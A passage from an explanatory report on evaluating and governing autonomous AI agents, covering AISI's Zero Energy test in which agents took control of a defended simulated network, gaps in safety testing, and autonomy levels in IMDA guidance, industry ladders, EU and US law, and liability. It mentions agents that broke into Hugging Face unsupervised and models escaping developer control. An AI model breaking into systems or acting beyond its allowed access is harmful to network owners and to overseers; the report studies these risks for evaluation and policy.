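ASEval measures how an agent reacts to dangerous input during ordinary work. In December 2026, by contrast, AISI reported a test of whether an agent *could* take over a well-defended network if told to. The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI had not planted a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated machine for administrators and automated protection on the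 computers.

Each agent started on a machine connected to the network but had no login. Its only instruction was to gain control of the research section by recovering the scrambled form of an administrator's password.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

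Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence, though with so few runs the true success rate could be as low as about 78%.

Progress was fast. AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, was weakly defended and had a planned route of 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI reported that in April the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed the route in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Both Astra models went further in Zero Energy by forming hypotheses, designing experiments, and building or repairing their own tools.

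Several conditions affect what the result means for a real company.

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' safeguards | Ordinary customers would meet refusals and monitoring |
| No security staff, human or AI, responded to alarms | A real team would have had about 15 hours to notice the faster model |
| A router error let the agents pose as machines inside the network | They could skip breaking in from outside |
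| One Windows protection for stored credentials was off | Stealing passwords was probably easier |
| The network had no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems | Real networks may be easier or harder to attack |
| The internet was off | The agents could not fetch tools or reach outsiders, as agents did in AISI's July tests |

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The result also doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But AISI also notes that a larger budget, better software around the model or human guidance might improve these results.

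In terms of the three measurements, Zero Energy mainly tests how much autonomy a model could sustain. The agents worked without help for 15 hours or more and completed the task. The test provides little evidence about what the same models do when nobody asks them to attack. The agents did no damage beyond gaining access, but an attacker with that access could delete or copy the research.

### Combinations that go untested

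The table sorts the main experiments by the kind of harm they test and by how much a person takes part, though some fit only partly.

| | A person approves actions | A person watches and can intervene | Nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information harm | Yan's simulated assistant | Tang and colleagues' deceptive websites, in part | ASEval's leaks |
| Infrastructure harm | Anthropic's planted dangerous commands | No direct test | ASEval's destructive commands; Zero Energy, up to gaining control |
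| Physical harm | No direct test | Informal trials with a robot in an office | DESPITE and CAPSafe, using simulated or written scenes |

Tests without people fill the right-hand column because they are easy to repeat. ASEval's users are scripts, so nobody can notice a strange command and refuse it. Experiments with real people mostly measure how they respond to one planted command or behave in a short simulated session. Researchers therefore know roughly how often agents fail and how often people miss failures, but seldom both for the same agent and the same danger. Multiplying the two rates could give a wrong estimate of how often failures go unnoticed, because the failures that get past a model's training may also be the ones that look most harmless to a human reviewer.

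Duration is another gap in these tests. ASEval's conversations average about three and a half user turns. Zero Energy's runs were far longer but had one goal and no other users to serve. Neither reproduces the conditions of an assistant that works for a company for six months, collecting memories and new permissions, or of the hundreds of OpenAI agents that shared a message board for weeks.

The physical row has the fewest entries. One AISI test comes close to measuring physical harm. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview got through Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 tries. This shows that a model can attack the software that runs machinery, but not whether a separate safety controller would have stopped a real machine in time.

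The missing test for the warehouse door would be fairly easy to run. The company could connect the door controller to a simulated door and have each worker approve or reject 100 commands, five of which would lower the door on somebody. Half of the workers would see only the agent's written request, and the other half would also see a camera picture of the doorway. Before the real door put anyone at risk, the manager would know how many of the dangerous commands each group caught and how long the workers took to answer.

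## Using the taxonomies in law, liability and company policy

The rating the invoice company gives its assistant may determine which manager approves the purchase, how often somebody reads the logs, or who pays if the warehouse door injures a driver. Voluntary frameworks and company policies often base these decisions on an agent's autonomy, while binding laws mostly base them on what a system is for or how much harm it does.

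### Singapore's framework

IMDA's framework, which reached version 1.5 in May 2026, is for organisations that build or buy agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The government's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), also presents the framework as guidance. A company that chooses not to follow it is still accountable if its agent pays the wrong supplier.

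IMDA defines an agent's action-space by its tools and permissions, and its autonomy by its instructions and how much people are involved. Four versions of a software engineering agent illustrate the difference.

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Lists the files in a directory but needs approval to read one; cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web and reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure |
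| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose faults; cannot write files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases new features independently |

IMDA doesn't say whether the closely supervised agent with many powers is riskier than the unsupervised one that can only read. Their risk depends on a longer list of factors, some of which affect the impact of a failure and others its likelihood. The next table applies the list to the payer, set up to pay invoices of up to £200 without asking and to wait for the clerk's approval for larger ones.

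| Factor | Affects | The payer |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error | Impact | Low, because payments have to be right |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Sees every supplier's prices and bank details |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Can change records and send money, but has only a few tools |
| Reversibility | Impact | The company can correct a record but may not recover a payment |
| Outside systems | Both | Reads email from anyone and sends instructions to a bank |
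| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure, unattended below £200 |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Mostly routine, with some unreadable scans |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | The company bought the agent and cannot inspect the model |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Low, with one agent working alone |

Unlike TrustX ARC, the framework has no scores or tiers. Once a company has filled in this table, IMDA leaves it to judge whether the risk that remains after its safeguards is tolerable. Two companies could make identical entries and reach opposite decisions, which is acceptable in voluntary guidance but would be awkward in a law.

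In the autonomy row, the company would also do better to record the agent's procedure and its supervision separately. IMDA's definition of autonomy includes human involvement, but its description of autonomy as a risk factor mentions only whether the agent plans its own work or follows a procedure. A payment agent that followed a strict procedure all weekend with nobody watching could therefore get a low autonomy rating.

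After identifying the risks, the company limits them. IMDA prefers access controls to written instructions, because a model may fail to follow an instruction but cannot use a tool that the software withholds. It also advises people not to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so a clerk who isn't allowed to release a £5,000 payment couldn't let an agent release one. In one of the framework's case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company, enforces such limits in hardware. Its human resources director issues a digital credential for each monthly payroll run. The credential sets which records the payroll agent may use and the most it may transfer, and the hardware blocks anything else.

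### When the clerk has to approve

IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, when the agent does something unusual, and wherever users have set their own limits. It gives payments as an example of an irreversible action, which suggests that the clerk should approve every payment. But it also describes an arrangement in which the agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. The payer's £200 limit fits this second passage better.

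The checkpoint for unusual behaviour covers part of the gap. If an invoice for £150 arrives with new bank details, the software can hold the payment for the clerk to check, even though the sum is below the limit. This would catch the fraudster's invoice without making the clerk check every small payment.

IMDA suggests countering approval fatigue with short requests that make the risk clear, and with a written justification for high-risk decisions. It also suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Suppose the clerk rejects one payment in 400 and takes three seconds over each. The clerk may be approving without reading, or the payer may be right nearly all the time. The company would have to check a sample of payments to find out.

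If the clerk is away, the software should refuse the action by default. A supplier may then get its money late, but the company can put that right more easily than it can recover a payment from a thief. The company should also treat a later change in the limit as a material change, because IMDA classes an adjustment of autonomy that way and says it may need a full governance review.

### Tiers inside companies

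Two other case studies in the framework show how companies turn such factors into categories. Dayos, which automates business software, scored each type of IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, went into a tier that the agent handles without an engineer, though a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes and releases to live systems.

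Dayos treats its lowest tier as fully reversible, which seems optimistic for access requests. The company can withdraw access from the wrong person in minutes, but that person may already have copied the files. The highest tier includes "permission modifications", and granting an access request normally modifies somebody's permissions. The same request could therefore fall into either tier, depending on how the employee words it.

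The drug company MSD has five levels, which take into account an agent's permissions, data and human oversight. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle go through an impact assessment, and those above may need an architecture review and tests. MSD is also building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and plans to have it in place before enabling the higher levels of autonomy. Both companies use an agent's category to decide how much work must be done before it can act.

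### The Gartner and Cloud Security Alliance ladders

Companies that don't want to design their own categories can adopt a published set of autonomy levels. The research firm Gartner (2026) proposes four. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes six, as a draft for discussion. Reavis is chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The rows below match the two sets of levels by their descriptions.

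| How the agent works | Gartner | Reavis | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads data and reports to the person who asked | 1 | 0 | Limit access, check logins, keep usage logs |
| Recommends actions that people carry out | 2 | 0 | Also test accuracy and train users not to over-rely on it |
| Acts after a person approves each action | 3 | 1 | Test security, keep an audit trail; the business owner signs off |
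| Carries out a plan that a person has approved | No exact match | 2 | A manager and the security team sign off |
| Acts alone within set limits | 4 | 3 | Monitor continuously and stop the agent if it crosses a threshold; a review board may sign off |
| Acts alone across a broad area while people watch for anomalies | 4 | 4 | Executives accept the risk in writing; weekly reviews |
| Sets its own goals | None | 5 | Reavis considers this unsuitable for companies today |

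An agent that pays small invoices on its own, up to a set limit, is at the top of Gartner's scale but only at level 3 of Reavis's, so the approval it needs could differ greatly between the two. Reavis's longer scale is more useful here because it distinguishes an agent with a £200 limit from one that can pay anyone any sum.

Gartner blames failures on companies that don't distinguish an agent's ability to act from its scope of access, but its own ladder partly combines the two. The agent can start changing things at level 3 and no longer needs approval for each step at level 4. The ladder has no obvious place for an agent that reads data all night and publishes a report before anyone checks it, because the lower levels cover only agents whose output is private or reviewed by a person. Reavis handles this better by proposing a separate table of capabilities. An agent that can spend money would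 need approval for each transaction at level 1, limits on batches at level 2, and limits on amounts and recipients at level 3.

There is little evidence yet that either ladder prevents harm. Gartner predicts that 40% of enterprises will demote or withdraw autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they discover only after incidents, but its announcement includes no data to support the figure. Reavis estimates, from conversations and industry surveys, that most organisations using agents have no formal classification. If so, even a rough ladder might help by making someone ask who approved what an agent is allowed to do, such as paying suppliers.

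### EU rules based on use

The EU's AI Act has no numbered levels of autonomy. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. This definition helps to decide whether the Act covers a system, but it does not distinguish the summariser from the payer, since both fit it.

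The Act's heavier duties depend on how a system is used, and apply to "high-risk" systems. These include many used in hiring and law enforcement, along with some safety components of regulated products. Their providers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Paying suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the payment agent would probably not count as high-risk even if it ran unattended with no limit on payments. A program that ranks job applicants probably would, even if a manager made every hiring decision.

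Autonomy becomes relevant once a system is in the high-risk category, because Article 14 of the Act then requires oversight that suits the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The Article provides no scale for measuring autonomy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because standards and national authorities weren't ready.

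That regulation also moves machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules and into the Machinery Regulation, which is to gain equivalent requirements by August 2028. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summarises the existing rules, under which a third party must assess six riskier categories of product. One category is safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning to ensure a safety function.

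If the warehouse installs a camera that stops the door when it recognises a person, and the camera's software keeps learning, the camera could need a third-party assessment. The language model that decides when to open and close the door makes far more decisions, but it might not need an assessment, provided the camera or the light beam handles safety. The wording is less clear on whether a model that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving.

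The Machinery Regulation comes close to limiting what an agent can do. It prohibits a self-evolving control system from making a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. This limit on the action space applies regardless of how many people supervise the machine.

### Laws that count deaths and damage

Some legal duties depend on the harm itself. The AI Act defines a "serious incident", and two US state laws define much larger disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both apply to developers of the most powerful models. The table gives the New York definition as the legislature first passed it in June 2025. Later amendments brought the act largely into line with SB 53.

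| Law and term | Harm | Part that human oversight plays |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incident | A death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | None in the definition |
| California SB 53, catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | One of three routes is a cyberattack or serious crime by a model with no meaningful human oversight |
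| New York RAISE Act (2025 text), critical harm | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage | One of two routes is a crime by a model acting with no meaningful human intervention |

The EU definition includes information, infrastructure and physical harm without ranking them. According to the European Commission page, it also covers harm that a system causes indirectly, so a wrong dose given by a chatbot could count, as could a falling door. Reversibility matters only for infrastructure. The 30-hour PocketOS outage would probably not qualify as infrastructure harm, because car rental bookings are unlikely to be critical infrastructure and the company recovered its data.

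California's definition covers three ways a model could cause deaths or property damage, and only one of them involves missing human oversight. The other two are expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The intrusion at Hugging Face resembles the case of missing oversight, since agents broke into another company while nobody was effectively supervising them. It fell far short of the threshold, because the published accounts describe no injuries and nothing like $1 billion in damage.

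The word "meaningful" could matter a lot in a real case. A developer might point to an employee who approved every command, and the victims might reply that the employee approved one every two seconds. A numbered autonomy level wouldn't settle the argument, because it doesn't depend on how carefully the employee reads the commands.

None of these laws assigns duties by a numbered level of autonomy, and no binding law on AI agents elsewhere appears to do so. Rules for cars sometimes do, such as California's regulations on testing autonomous vehicles, which refer to SAE levels 3, 4 and 5. But driving is one well-defined task, unlike most agents' work.

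### Moving liability from user to developer

If the door controller lowers the door on a driver and the driver sues for negligence, the driver ordinarily has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, explains that this is hard with agents because different companies may have built the model, the software around it and its tools, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen the particular mistake.

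The brief proposes assigning liability according to who controls the agent. It sorts agents into five levels by how general their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and what outside systems they can reach. Users would bear most of the liability at the lower levels, and developers would bear more as users lost control. At level 5, strict liability might be appropriate, meaning a developer could be liable even after taking reasonable care.

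In the driver's case, the warehouse company would bear most of the responsibility if one of its workers approved each movement of the door. If the product moved the door by itself and gave the company no way to intervene, more of the responsibility would shift to the developer. The brief is less clear about the middle levels. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift at level 3, but a later passage groups level 3 with the levels at which the user is in charge. *Levels of Autonomy*, the workshop paper from which the brief was developed, describes the taxonomy as preliminary.

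This proposal is modelled on British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised car is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives itself, and the company behind the system is responsible for the driving instead. A 2018 law makes the insurer compensate an injured person first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under a similar arrangement, an injured warehouse driver could receive compensation before the door company and the software company had settled who was at fault.

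The 2024 Act tests for autonomy with a single threshold, although Interface describes the British system as based on levels of autonomy. A car drives autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The user can have the immunity only if the car is also officially authorised. Interface acknowledges that agents have no such authorisation, and that the British rules had no track record when it wrote in April 2025.

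The comparison with cars is also weak because a company can easily expand what an agent is able to do, which a passenger cannot do with a car during a trip. For example, the company might connect the agent to a new payment tool in an afternoon. The developer may then be liable for an agent whose range of actions someone else expanded.

### When the user sets the level

Users often choose an agent's level of autonomy. The AI Agent Index rated Claude Code from level 1 to level 4, depending on its mode. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's case studies, normally asks before it changes files or runs commands, but users and organisations can set more permissive defaults for each project.

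If a user's liability simply fell as the agent's autonomy rose, the warehouse company could reduce its liability by no longer requiring the worker's approval. The door would become more dangerous, and the developer would pay for more of the injuries. Interface calls this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the cost. It argues that users should keep a duty to choose and supervise agents carefully, and that neither users nor developers should be entirely free of liability.

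This answer is sensible, but it means that a court can't decide the case from the level alone. The court would also need to know who chose the setting, what the developer had told the company about it, and who could most easily have prevented the injury. The developer should bear more of the liability if it shipped the product with approvals off and hid the option to turn them on, and the company should bear more if it turned off a safeguard that was on by default.

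Britain's 2018 law on self-driving cars already has a narrow rule of this kind. An insurer doesn't have to compensate the person in charge of a car if that person's negligence in letting the car start driving itself was the only cause of the accident. The same principle would suit a manager who lets an untested agent control the warehouse door.

Existing product law can also make developers liable without relying on levels of autonomy. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim for a defect without proving carelessness. It also covers the loss of data, unless the data is used for professional purposes. The injured driver could therefore have a claim under the directive, but a company would have to rely on its contract or on other law if an agent deleted its supplier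 records.

### Autonomy certificates

Liability rules mostly apply after an accident. Feng and colleagues propose a check beforehand, called an autonomy certificate. This digital document states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. Other developers and agents could read it before working with that agent.

To get a certificate, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The outside body would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or send the case back for revision. Feng and colleagues suggest that the issuer could be a government agency such as AISI, a non-profit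 organisation such as METR, or a for-profit company.

A company that issues certificates and earns fees from developers would have a reason to be lenient, since being strict might lose it customers. A government agency would be more independent but might struggle to test thousands of agents. The proposal doesn't settle who would pay, or who would be liable if a certified agent exceeded its level.

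Certificates would also need frequent renewal, because a new tool or environment can invalidate one, although Feng and colleagues would allow a faster review for minor changes. If the company gave the payer access to another database, the developer would have to submit an updated case. This would be inconvenient, but it would make someone consider the new permission before the agent used it.

A certificate would be most reliable where software enforces the limit. If the payer can't send money until a clerk presses a button, a tester can check the limit by trying to get around the button. It is much harder to prove that an agent will always recognise a consequential action and ask about it. Buyers would learn little about severity from even a well-tested certificate, so they would still need to see the tools and environment listed beside the number.

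### Simple levels and low labels

The best argument for simple levels is that busy people can use them. A board member, an insurer and a clerk can all understand that an agent at a certain level acts without asking. Reavis points out that the SAE levels gave carmakers, regulators and insurers a shared vocabulary. A profile with twelve scores is more informative, but a small company may never fill it in. Clear levels can also encourage better design. Interface argues that developers would have a reason to add approval steps and other controls if a higher standard of care applied to the most autonomous agents.

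The same incentive could lead companies to change the label without changing the agent. California's rules for testing self-driving cars have already produced a difficult case. They require companies that test cars at SAE level 3 or above to hold a permit and report collisions. Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that its city-street driving software was level 2 because the driver had to supervise it, so the company did not file those reports. In 2022 the department said it was reconsidering whether the rules should apply. Tesla's label was defensible under the definitions, even though the software was doing much of the driving.

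An agent's level would be easier to understate than a car's. On Reavis's scale, an agent that works through an approved plan is at level 2 and needs no review board, while one that decides within limits is at level 3 and may need one. A team in a hurry could have the clerk approve a weekly plan that reads "pay all valid invoices". The agent would still decide which invoices were valid, as it would at level 3, but it would be classed as level 2 on paper. Reavis doesn't say how an auditor would verify a claimed level.

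Duties that rise with autonomy could lead a company to keep a bad safeguard. It might keep asking a person to approve commands so that its agent stays at a lower autonomy level, although in Anthropic's experiment an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

Rules based on use have loopholes too. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, whether an AI component has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider intends, so the provider's description strongly affects the classification. A provider that considers a listed system not to be high-risk must document its reasons before sale, register the system, and show the assessment to a national authority on request. The same requirements would help with autonomy levels, because a provider takes a greater risk in using a false label when it has to document its reasons.

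Harm thresholds are the hardest to avoid by relabelling, because assigning a door controller a different autonomy level doesn't change whether a driver was injured. They also apply late. SB 53's threshold would not cover a warehouse door that injures one person at a time.

The invoice company can limit the problem in its own policy by basing each label on facts that an auditor can check, such as the permissions on the payer's account, the payments that went out without approval last month, and how long the clerk spent on the rest. If the facts fit two levels, the policy could assign the higher one until the team shows otherwise. It could also require a security review for any agent that can send money or move the door, whatever its level, so that a team couldn't avoid the most important check by choosing a lower level.
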